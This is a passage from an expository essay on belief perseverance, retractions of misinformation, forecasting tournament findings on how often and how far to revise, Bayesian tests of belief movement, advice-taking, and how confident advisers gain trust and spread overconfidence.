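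Participants who had supposedly failed went on thinking badly of themselves, so vanity can't explain why the beliefs persisted. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the participants and overheard the explanation also kept their first impressions.

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether a belief about the world would survive in the same way. The researchers gave Stanford undergraduates descriptions of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, with each man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious option. For half the students, the successful firefighter preferred risks, and for the other half he preferred caution. Some students then learned that the researchers had invented both men, that other students had seen the opposite pattern, and that the researchers did not know which pattern was true.

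In the second experiment, 60 students predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. Among students who hadn't yet learned that the cases were fictitious, those who had read about a successful risk-taker expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option 42 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter expected them to choose it 38.5 points less often. The two groups were about 81 points apart. Among students who had learned that the cases were fictitious, the groups were still 36 points apart.

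Interviews afterwards suggested that the students had understood and believed the correction but thought it had little to do with their own opinions. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

### Explanations that stand on their own

Anderson and colleagues think that people keep such beliefs because they have come up with explanations for them. A student who reads about a successful risk-taking firefighter may imagine him running into a burning building while a timid colleague watches, while one who reads about a successful cautious firefighter may imagine a reckless colleague endangering everyone. Either story still seems plausible after the student learns that the two firefighters never existed.

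To test this, the researchers asked some students to write down an explanation of the pattern before telling them that the cases were fictitious. These students' predictions remained about 68 points apart, compared with 36 for students who hadn't written one. Each group had only ten students, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the first experiment, students whose explanations gave a general reason, such as the need to take risks in a fire, held on to their beliefs more firmly than students who merely restated the two cases. This tendency was weak in the second experiment.

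In the related continued influence effect, people keep relying on a claim after someone has retracted it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks has shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals in the water, and then that there is no evidence against the company. Many still think the company should take responsibility. The retraction leaves the shutdown unexplained. Retractions work better when they supply another cause, but even then they often don't remove the effect completely.

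One theory is that people never fully revise their picture of what happened. Another is that they store both the claim and its retraction but sometimes recall only the claim. Hey and colleagues compared these theories by giving 435 people a news report in which the claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who the source was before reading each statement and others only afterwards. The source's credibility affected their final judgements only if they knew it beforehand, while they were still forming their picture of events. This supports the theory of incomplete revision, although some other results didn't fit it.

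Jurors face the same difficulty when a judge tells them to disregard inadmissible evidence. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, cite research showing that such evidence still affects verdicts.

### How much a retraction achieves

More recent experiments confirm that retractions help but often leave part of the false belief in place. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, reused the firefighter question with 366 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant that risk-takers make better firefighters, the average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after participants read an invented study. It fell only to 5.10 when they learned the study was invented, so the retraction undid about a third of the change.

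In the firefighter experiment, 68.5% of participants showed belief perseverance by the researchers' definition. *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024) reports that only 42% of 876 people did so after reading an invented article about the productivity of remote workers. The researchers suggest that people resisted the article more because most already had opinions about remote work. But they also used a stricter definition, counting only people who remained at least 0.5 points from their original opinion, rather than 0.2. The retraction of the remote-work article undid about 27% of the average change in opinion, slightly less than in the firefighter experiment, so people may have been no better at giving up what they had learned from it.

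Some beliefs do disappear with their evidence. *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* (2015) found that clearing an accused researcher largely restored people's opinion of them. In three experiments in *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), a false and damaging claim about someone strongly affected what participants thought of him. After a retraction, one experiment found a small lasting effect and the other two found none. The claim had fitted well with everything else participants knew about him, so coherence is apparently not always enough to sustain a false belief.

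Researchers disagree about how well corrections work for scientific misinformation. Chan and Albarracín combined 245 results from 75 studies and found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Chan and Albarracín explain in their reply (2025) that the analysis combined several kinds of research, including studies of belief perseverance and of continued influence. An average over such different experiments is a poor guide to any one kind of correction. Simmons objects to such averages more generally in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), because they almost always include badly designed studies. The firefighter and remote-work experiments are more informative here because researchers measured the same people's opinions before the false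 information, after it and after the retraction.

### When people have forgotten their reasons

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people don't keep track of the reasons for their beliefs and can't be expected to, because recording the source of every belief would take far more effort than it is worth. Someone may know which bridge in her town is the oldest but have no idea where she learned it. If she read it in a guidebook and later finds out that the guidebook is full of errors, she won't connect those errors with her belief about the bridge. Harman accepted that people should give up a belief once they realise that all their reasons for it were bad, but thought they often have no way of realising this.

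This is a good defence of beliefs whose sources people have forgotten, but it is less convincing for the firefighter students, who read the cases and the correction in the same session. They could reply that they had since thought of a better reason, so they no longer relied on the cases. Anderson and colleagues agree that this can be legitimate, because even an invented case may draw someone's attention to a real cause or remind her of genuine evidence she had overlooked.

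The reply is weaker because students who read the opposite cases found opposite reasons just as convincing, and everyone had learned from the correction that the other group existed. This was higher-order evidence that a student's explanation would have seemed compelling whichever way the researchers had arranged the cases, and therefore that its plausibility was a poor sign that it was true.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

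Beliefs can also survive because people examine evidence against them more critically than evidence for them. Thomas Kelly asked whether this can be reasonable. Someone who studies an unwelcome result closely may find a real flaw in it, and she would be wrong to ignore the flaw just because she was hoping to find one.

Bayes' rule supports scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more closely when the belief it contradicts is well supported. Suppose a scientist has a well-founded credence of 0.95 in a theory, and the studies she reads reach the right conclusion 80% of the time. If a study contradicts the theory, the chance that the study is wrong is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 83%. If a study supports the theory, the chance that it is wrong is only about 1%. If she can check only one, she should check the one that contradicts the theory.

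Overconfidence weakens this argument. If only 60% of the claims she holds at 0.95 are true, the chance that the unwelcome study is wrong falls to about 27%, and the chance that the welcome one is wrong rises to about 14%. She should still check the unwelcome study first, but she can no longer assume the welcome one is right.

She also has to remember which studies she checked. Suppose six studies support her view and six oppose it, and three studies in each group have serious flaws. If she checks only the opposing studies, she will reject three and count six against three in her favour. She was right to reject those three, but if she had checked all twelve, the count would have been three against three. Kelly's argument therefore justifies discounting the studies she found flawed, but not assuming that the ones she never examined are sound.

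### Knowing that millions disagree

People can also hold on to a belief when the only challenge to it is that others disagree. In *Mechanisms of Belief Persistence in the Face of Societal Disagreement*, Oktar and Lombrozo asked 356 Americans about one of 16 controversial claims, such as that there is an afterlife, that eating meat is immoral or that vaccines do not cause autism. Participants gave their opinion and estimated how many Americans shared it, with an average estimate of 46%. The researchers then asked whether this disagreement made them question their view, and 86% did not report that it did. In a second experiment with 354 people, 87% did not.

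Participants in the first experiment explained their answers in their own words. Of those who held firm, 27% said that their opponents had worse evidence or were worse at judging it, and 16% said something like "everyone is entitled to their opinion". Only about 3% mentioned the personal or social cost of changing their minds. Another 37% gave answers that the researchers couldn't classify clearly. Participants appealed to evidence most often on scientific questions. On religious questions, they were more likely than usual to say that nobody could know the answer or that it was a matter of opinion.

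The second experiment asked participants to rate possible explanations for holding firm from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Explanations based on evidence and competence received the highest average rating, 3.84, which is slightly below the midpoint. Participants differed much more in their reasons for holding firm than in whether they did so. Oktar and Lombrozo acknowledge that participants may have made up their reasons afterwards, but think this is unlikely.

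These results don't show that 85% of people are unreasonable. The participants presumably knew about these disagreements before the experiment and may already have allowed for them. Someone could also become slightly less confident without feeling that she had questioned her view. The evidence overwhelmingly supports some of the claims, such as the one about vaccines, so people who accept them have good reason to hold firm. But people held firm at similar rates in all four subjects, from about 80% on science to 93% on morality in the second experiment. If they were mainly responding to the strength of their evidence, one would expect them to be firmest about science.

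### Warnings and arguments for the other side

In their original experiments, Ross and colleagues generally eliminated participants' false beliefs about their own ability by explaining belief perseverance to them as well as telling them that the results were fake. Specific corrections also work better than vague ones. Greenspan and Loftus showed people a video of a theft and then used leading questions to suggest false details, such as that the thief had taken a camera when he had taken a wallet. A week after an ordinary explanation of the experiment, some participants still gave the false answers. In a second study, the false details no longer affected people who had received an explanation that identified those details.

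*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) found that standard debriefing explanations were especially likely to fail when the false material was partisan. Giving people a full correction and requiring them to affirm that the material was false returned their answers to where they had started, though some may have affirmed this without believing it.

A correction can change what someone believes without changing how the memory feels. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), 52% of participants believed in an event that had never happened. This fell to 7% immediately after the researchers told them the truth, and was 8% three days later. Fewer participants had claimed to remember the event, and their number fell more slowly. In an earlier experiment that Greenspan and Loftus describe, a participant accepted that a childhood balloon ride had never taken place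 but added, "I really still have images of the balloon." Similarly, a person who recalibrates her confidence can lower her credence while still feeling just as sure.

Another remedy is to think about how the opposite could be true. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared this with telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Participants in one experiment judged new evidence on social issues, and those in another tested their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both. It probably works better because it gives people a specific task, while those who already think they are fair can't see what an instruction to be fair requires them to change.

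Siebert and Siebert compared several remedies among participants whose beliefs had persisted. The table shows the average distance between their original and final opinions on the seven-point scale. Zero means the false information had no remaining effect.

| Remedy | Firefighters | Remote work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| Writing arguments for the opposite view | 0.78 | Not tested |
| Reading a warning about belief perseverance | 0.76 | 0.84 |
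| Reading counter-arguments | −0.12 | 0.49 |
| Reading both the warning and counter-arguments | Not tested | 0.11 |

Counter-arguments worked much better when the researchers supplied them than when participants had to invent their own. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some participants may not have tried or may have struggled to think of any. The firefighter results probably exaggerate the benefit of all three remedies, because each also reminded participants that the study was invented, while the comparison group got no reminder. In both experiments, the researchers measured opinions soon after the remedy, so the results don't show whether the benefit lasts.

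In everyday life, a person who disagrees is a convenient source of counter-arguments. Someone who dismisses a peer without listening may have to think of the opposing case herself, which worked less well in the firefighter experiment. But counter-arguments can persuade people whether or not they are true. In that experiment, the arguments for caution moved opinions by more than a point, although nobody had shown that cautious firefighters do better. A listener therefore has to check a peer's arguments as carefully as her own.

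## Forecasters who revise often and in small steps

People in the firefighter experiment lost nothing by keeping a false belief, but in a forecasting tournament, a bad forecast lowers a forecaster's standing every day it stays unchanged. The best forecasters in one four-year tournament revised their forecasts often, usually by a little. Other people can learn from this, though probably not by forcing themselves to make smaller changes.

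### The tournament and its scores

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency called IARPA ran a competition to find better ways of forecasting world events. Five university teams entered, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. The project asked thousands of volunteers nearly 500 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Volunteers chose their questions, answered with probabilities and could revise their answers until the question closed, typically after about three months. The project paid them for taking part, whatever their accuracy, but also published a leaderboard.

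Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the tournament used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes. It runs from 0 to 2, so scores are twice as large as in the rain example. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 90% chance that Berlusconi will go, and therefore a 10% chance that he will stay. If he goes, she scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If he stays, she scores (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Someone who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

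This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' 90% forecasts came true about 70% of the time. Those forecasts would have averaged 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.5, the same as if the experts had said 50% every time. If they had said 70%, they would have averaged 0.42, a better score.

Each forecast counted every day until the volunteer changed it. If she said 70% for the first half of the time a question was open and 90% for the second half, and the event happened, she scored 0.18 on each day of the first half and 0.02 on each day of the second, for an average of 0.10. If she had never revised, she would have scored 0.18. Because some questions were harder than others, the researchers ranked volunteers by comparing their scores with other people's on the same questions.

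### Three ways to measure a change of mind

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 of the project's forecasts, on 481 questions. Their main results come from 515 volunteers who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They measured three habits separately:

- **Frequency** is how many different forecasts a person makes on a question, including the first.
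- **Magnitude** is the average size of her revisions.
- **Confirmation** is how often she enters the same forecast again.

For example, a volunteer might enter 25%, confirm it by entering 25% again, move to 45% and then drop to 9%. She would have made three different forecasts, and one of her four entries would be a confirmation. Her two revisions would be 20 and 36 percentage points, which average 28 points. The average volunteer made two different forecasts per question and revised by 20 points at a time. About a fifth of all entries were confirmations.

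A surprising event can cause both a large revision and a bad score on the same question. Atanasov and colleagues therefore measured each person's habits on a random half of her questions and her accuracy on the other half. They estimated that an untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36, where lower scores are better. The table shows how that score would change if one habit were a standard deviation below or above average and the others stayed the same.

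| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Different forecasts per question | 0.39 (1.1 forecasts) | 0.33 (2.8 forecasts) |
| Average size of revisions | 0.33 (10 points) | 0.39 (31 points) |
| Share of entries that are confirmations | 0.35 (1%) | 0.37 (37%) |

Volunteers who revised often and in small steps had an average score of 0.292 (lower is better), while those who made rare, large revisions averaged 0.432. About 0.12 of that 0.14 gap came from resolution, and only 0.02 from calibration. Recalibration could have improved the second group's average by at most 0.023, to 0.409, which is still much worse than the first group's.

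Each season, the project named the top 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. They then averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and revised by 11 points at a time. Even among superforecasters, those who revised in smaller steps were more accurate. Those who revised more often also seemed to do better, but with only 175 people this could have been chance.

### Good first forecasts and regular attention

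Frequent revisions and small ones seem to reflect different strengths. People who took small steps were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised often were no better than others at first, but their last forecasts were much better. (Language models that make forecasts also generally improve as they do more research, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), although greater confidence doesn't always mean a better forecast.)

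Frequent revisers also logged in more often, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. Those who took small steps did better on reasoning tests but were no more diligent. Atanasov compares the two groups to the tortoise and the hare in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, and says the best forecasters combined the strengths of both.

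The mix of questions may have exaggerated the benefit of small steps. About 73% of the questions that the researchers could classify were about events that could have happened by a certain date but didn't. A forecaster does well on such questions by lowering her probability a little every week or so. On the remaining questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was only about a third as strong, and could have been due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply where a single event can sharply change the probability of an outcome, as in professional sport or clinical trials.

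### An hour of training

The project randomly assigned about half the volunteers to an hour of training each season. The training taught them to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. To forecast an American election, for example, they might count how often the candidate leading in mid-October won. They also learned to average conflicting evidence, such as two polls with different leaders, instead of believing the one they liked.

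Trained volunteers were about 8–10% more accurate than untrained ones in each of the four seasons. Their revisions were 12% smaller on average and about 15% more frequent, though the difference in frequency could have been due to chance. Because the project assigned the training at random, these results are strong evidence that a short course can improve forecasts for months. They are more encouraging than the results of most attempts to reduce doctors' overconfidence.

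Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the training's benefit, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 55%. But this doesn't prove that smaller revisions made anyone more accurate, because the researchers randomised the training but let people choose how much to revise. Volunteers who had learned to use base rates probably made better first forecasts, which would have raised their scores and given them less to revise.

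### Why copying the small steps doesn't work

The training never told anyone to make small revisions, and a simulation suggests such advice would have made forecasts worse. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the volunteers' last forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the scores as much as 4% worse. Revisions that were 20–30% larger made them 0.3% better, and even people who already took small steps would have gained slightly from larger ones. Small revisions were a sign that someone had started close to the right answer, and a person who starts far from it needs to move a long way.

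How far a forecaster should move depends on how much more likely the news would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. Suppose she gives a prime minister a 30% chance of resigning this year, or odds of 3 to 7. If she reads a rumour that is only 1.1 times as likely to appear if he is going to resign, her odds become 3.3 to 7 and she should move to 32%. If his coalition partner walks out instead, and a walkout is ten times as likely if he is going to resign, her odds become 30 to 7 and she should move to 81%. A rule against moving more than five points would leave her at 35%.

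In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. General advice to revise beliefs by less, or by more, therefore cannot correct both mistakes.

### How much a rational person's beliefs should move

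We can check someone's revisions without knowing how strong each piece of news was, which is often hard to judge. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her credence, so uncertainty is highest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when she is certain. If she follows Bayes' rule from a correct starting point, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

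Suppose a forecaster's credence is *p* today and will be *q* tomorrow. She doesn't know what *q* will be, but she must expect it to equal *p* on average, because if she expected it to be higher, she should already have raised *p*.

1. The expected movement is the average of (*q* − *p*)². Because *q* averages *p*, this comes to the average of *q*² minus *p*².
2. The expected fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which also comes to the average of *q*² minus *p*².
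3. The two are equal each day, so they are equal over any number of days.

Someone with a credence of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so she should expect 0.09 of movement if she will eventually learn the answer, and less if she won't. A single swing from 0.9 to 0.1 produces 0.8² = 0.64 of movement, about seven times as much.

One such swing still proves nothing, because 0.09 is only an average. For her credence to average 0.9, it can fall to 0.1 at most one time in nine, and that often only if she becomes certain the other eight times. Anyone who follows the news on enough questions will sometimes have to make such a change. But the chance that she should go from 0.9 to 0.1, back to 0.9 and down to 0.1 again on the same question is at most 1/9 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about one in 700. Swinging once on each of many questions is equally suspicious. If she holds 90 unrelated claims at 0.9,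 she should expect no more than 8.1 of total movement, and thirty swings would add up to 19.2.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters from the same tournament. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, especially if they were active. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who revised in small steps came close to the right amount of movement, while those who revised in large steps moved far too much.

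Overconfident first forecasts could explain why people moved too much even though the simulation suggests that slightly larger revisions would have helped. If only 70% of the claims that someone holds at 0.9 are true, and she learns each answer all at once, her average movement is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, nearly three times what it should be. Yet she would do better to move further from her first forecasts before she learns the answers. Overreacting to weak news and underreacting to strong news could have a similar effect.

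The test can miss people who ignore news. Suppose that 90% of the claims that someone gives a probability of 0.9 are true, and that she ignores all news until she learns the answer. Her average movement is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, as it should be. She passes the test and is well calibrated, but her Brier score will be worse than if she had used the news to improve her forecasts. Conversely, Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who forgets everything except the latest piece of news can be perfectly calibrated even though her forecasts move far too much.

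### Forecasts that drift in one direction

A rational forecaster's probability can rise a little every week. She may seem to be reacting too slowly, since an observer could predict next week's rise and wonder why she doesn't make the whole change now. But only the average of her possible future credences has to equal her present one, so a rise can be more likely than a fall.

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Suppose there are ten weeks left and a 5% chance of a gaffe each week. His chance of winning is 0.95^10, or about 60%. After a week without a gaffe it is 63%, and after another it is 66%. A forecaster can be 95% sure that her estimate will rise next week, but she shouldn't raise it yet, because there is also a 5% chance that it will fall to zero.

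Most questions about whether something will happen by a deadline work like this in reverse, so the probability drifts down as time runs out. A milder drift is common even without a deadline. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim should usually expect the next piece of evidence to support it. She might see an 80% chance of moving up to 85% and a 20% chance of dropping to 60%, which averages out to 80%.

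To tell whether a forecaster revises too slowly, we have to check how often her revised forecasts come true. If events that she has gradually raised to 70% happen 90% of the time, she should have moved faster. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that on the forecasting website Metaculus, events that could happen at any time before a deadline were less likely than forecasters said. The forecasters may have lowered their probabilities too slowly, or the scoring rules may have given them a reason to report probabilities they didn't believe.

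### Disagreement as evidence

A forecaster can treat a peer's disagreement like any other news, by asking how much more likely it would be if her own forecast were wrong than if it were right. The adviser who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to deny a false claim as a true one, so his denial lowered a credence of 0.9 to 0.69. If he were right only 55% of the time, her credence should fall only to 0.88. If she had already allowed for his opinion when she settled on 0.9, hearing it again should change nothing.

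This gives steadfast people a good reason to stay almost where they are when a dissenter is unreliable or repeats something they have already taken into account, and conciliatory people a good reason to insist on a large change when the dissenter has a strong record and has looked into the matter independently. It doesn't support always staying put or always meeting in the middle.

The tournament also tested whether forecasters do better when they know what other people think. In the first year, it randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone, some to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some to discuss the questions in teams. Mellers and colleagues report that volunteers who saw the distribution were more accurate than those who worked without it, and that the teams were more accurate still. A forecaster who ignored everyone who disagreed with her would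 have given up that advantage. To use it fully, though, she would need to know how accurate each of them was, and few people outside a tournament have a published accuracy score.

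## Taking advice and rewarding confident advisers

Outside forecasting tournaments, people usually have to decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with them without seeing a score of that person's past accuracy. Psychologists find that most people move their estimates too little towards another person's. They also find that people are more willing to follow an adviser who sounds confident, which gives advisers a reason to sound more confident than they are.

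### How far people move

In the standard experiment, one participant, called the judge, estimates a number, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, alongside their first answer and an estimate from someone in an earlier study. They earned a bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average.

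Psychologists measure the adviser's influence with the weight of advice, |*f* − *i*| / |*a* − *i*|, where *i* is the judge's initial estimate, *a* is the advice and *f* is her final estimate. Suppose she first says 1905, the adviser says 1830, and she settles on 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.27. Ignoring the advice would give 0, adopting it would give 1, and averaging the two estimates would give 0.5.

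The average weight on advice in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. They had no good reason to favour their own judgements, since the advisers were students like them and slightly more accurate. The tendency to give advice too little weight is called egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found it among people who could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give the usual average as 0.2 to 0.3, though many experiments have found figures nearer 0.4, and nearer 0.5 when the adviser seems to be an expert.

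Responses vary a lot around these averages. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) describes four experiments by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) in which judges picked one of the two estimates nearly half the time and averaged them only about a fifth of the time. When people disagree about a number, they therefore often keep their own estimate or adopt the other person's outright.

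Judges take some account of how much they know when they weigh advice. The more accurate half of Yaniv's students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable judges also gave less weight to advice that was further from their own answer.

Yaniv's explanation, that judges know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the adviser's, resembles Lackey's argument about personal information. However, in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) found that people tended to average two estimates when both came from others, but often ignored advice when one was their own, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy. Neither unequal access to reasons nor people's inflated beliefs about themselves adequately explained the difference.

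### When to average and when to choose

The Suez Canal opened in 1869. The judge's estimate of 1905 is 36 years too late and the adviser's estimate of 1830 is 39 years too early, but their average, 1867.5, is only 1.5 years too early. The errors largely cancel because the two estimates are on opposite sides of the truth, which psychologists call bracketing.

If the adviser had said 1925, both estimates would have been too late. Their average, 1915, would be 46 years out, which is exactly the average of the two errors, 36 and 56. Over many questions, averaging therefore does no worse than picking an estimate at random, and it does better if the estimates ever bracket the truth. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) found that people often miss this and think the average of two estimates is only as accurate as the average judge. (Averaging suits rough estimates,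 not exact sums like the restaurant bill.)

Using only the more accurate person's estimate can still beat averaging if that person is much more accurate. Let *J* be the judge's average squared error and *A* the adviser's. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, averaging their estimates gives an average squared error of (*J* + *A*)/4, which is smaller than *J* as long as *A* is less than three times *J*. The table shows what happens to a judge whose typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 30 years.

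| Adviser's typical error | Error after averaging | Best weight of advice | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 21.2 years | 0.50 | 21.2 years |
| 40 years | 25.0 years | 0.36 | 24.0 years |
| 60 years | 33.5 years | 0.20 | 26.8 years |

The worst of these advisers typically errs by twice as much as the judge. She would do better to keep her own estimate than to average it with his, but better still to move a fifth of the way towards his.

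Judges rarely know how accurate they are compared with their advisers. Suppose a judge and her adviser are equally accurate, but she thinks her squared error is only a third of his. She will give his advice a weight of 0.25, and her typical error will fall from 30 years to 23.7, rather than to the 21.2 she would get by weighting the two estimates equally. She still gets most of the benefit, and would lose much more by ignoring his advice altogether. Yaniv's students also gave advice too little weight. It cut their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, and giving it the extra weight it deserved would have cut the error by only another one to three years.

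Soll and Larrick concluded that averaging two people's estimates is usually better than choosing one of them. Choosing is better when one person is much more accurate and the judge can tell who it is, especially if both people share a bias. If both tend to guess dates that are too late, for example, the true date will seldom fall between their guesses.

Forming an opinion before hearing advice seems to be part of the problem. Yaniv (2012) found that people who couldn't form their own opinion before seeing other people's estimates were more accurate but less confident. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) identifies circumstances in which following advice makes overconfidence worse. For example, two people with the same misconception may each become surer when they find that they agree.

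### Why certainty is persuasive

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence or accuracy. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it with two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought he knew more. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone says people credit a more confident adviser with more correct judgements even when he hasn't made more.

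Trusting confident advisers more is reasonable when they sound surer on the questions they get right. Suppose advisers answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and say they are certain on half of those 60 and on a tenth of the 40 they get wrong. They are then right 30 of the 34 times they claim certainty, or 88%. A listener who trusts those answers more than the rest is using good evidence, as is a jury that relies on the confidence an eyewitness expressed at a fair first lineup.

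Advisers also need a reason not to exaggerate their confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that in some earlier experiments advisers earned more when the judge was right, so they wanted to be well calibrated, and the judges knew it. Many professional advisers instead earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is good. If they also lose nothing by being wrong, they can claim to be certain without risk.

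Some listeners are warier of highly confident advisers. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself seemed fairly certain. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by varying their confidence more, even if they were less confident on average. Varied confidence is a sensible thing to look for, because if an adviser is equally sure of everything, listeners can't use that confidence to tell which predictions are more likely to be right, but advisers can fake variation as well as certainty.

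### Status, and what happens when people find out

Cameron Anderson and colleagues ran six studies for *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012) and found that overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. Overconfident people behaved in ways that made them seem competent, and wanting status made people more overconfident.

Studies seem to conflict on whether people lose credibility when their overconfidence is exposed. Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues gave people fictional eyewitness testimony, then revealed that the witness had made a mistake. The mistake badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did less harm to an unsure one's. In Price and Stone's study, however, students still preferred the overconfident adviser even though they had information about his accuracy.

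Sah and colleagues suspected that Tenney's participants had found it easier to compare confidence with accuracy. They asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% sure of each answer. On the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by at least 20 pounds, and participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence raised the accurate adviser's ratings, but participants gave low ratings to the adviser who was confident and wrong.

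In a second study, participants either couldn't find out how accurate the adviser had been or had to pay to do so. Confident advisers were then more influential whether or not they were right. Participants were also less interested in buying the accuracy records of more confident advisers, so the advisers who most needed checking were the least likely to be checked. People often can't check a language model's answer either, and then they have to judge it mostly by how confident it sounds.

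Even free feedback may take a while to expose ordinary overconfidence. An adviser who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row is easy to spot, but one who claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a 53% chance of making no more than one mistake in the first five answers, which wouldn't look suspicious.

However, Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore reported in 2013 that group members still viewed overconfident people positively after learning how well those people had actually done. Their results may differ from Tenney's because Tenney asked participants whether to believe a witness about a particular event, whereas Kennedy and her colleagues studied a person's standing in a group. That standing may also depend on how helpful or likeable the person is. If so, someone exposed as overconfident could lose trust on one question without losing much influence over the next.

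### How overconfidence spreads

Confident people can also make those around them more confident. In *The social transmission of overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and Tenney, 2021), 104 students judged strangers' personalities from photographs and estimated how they ranked against other students. They then worked in randomly assigned pairs for 15 minutes and again estimated their own rank on the earlier task. Partners' overplacement was not significantly correlated before they worked together (−0.12), but the correlation was 0.32 afterwards.

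A second experiment, with 425 participants, controlled what people saw. Before guessing weights from photographs, some participants saw the results of a partner, supposedly an earlier participant, whose two guesses ranked at about the 25th percentile, worse than about three-quarters of people. The partner claimed to be at about the 90th percentile in one version and about the 27th, which was nearly right, in another. On average, participants who saw the boastful partner ranked themselves 15 percentile points too high, while those who saw the realistic one ranked themselves 11 points too low. People who saw no partner were close to accurate.

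The boast affected participants even though they could see the partner's true rank beside the false claim and had a better chance of a prize if they ranked themselves accurately. Cheng and colleagues then showed these participants' answers to 255 new people. Those shown answers from someone who had seen the boaster overplaced themselves by about 9 points more than those shown answers from someone who had seen the realistic person, although they had never seen the boaster.

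In later experiments, the effect lasted for days and carried over to an unrelated task. This would be hard to explain if seeing a high number had only pulled people's own estimates upwards briefly, without changing what they thought of themselves. The effect appeared only when the confident person belonged to the participant's own group.

### What firmness is worth when it pays

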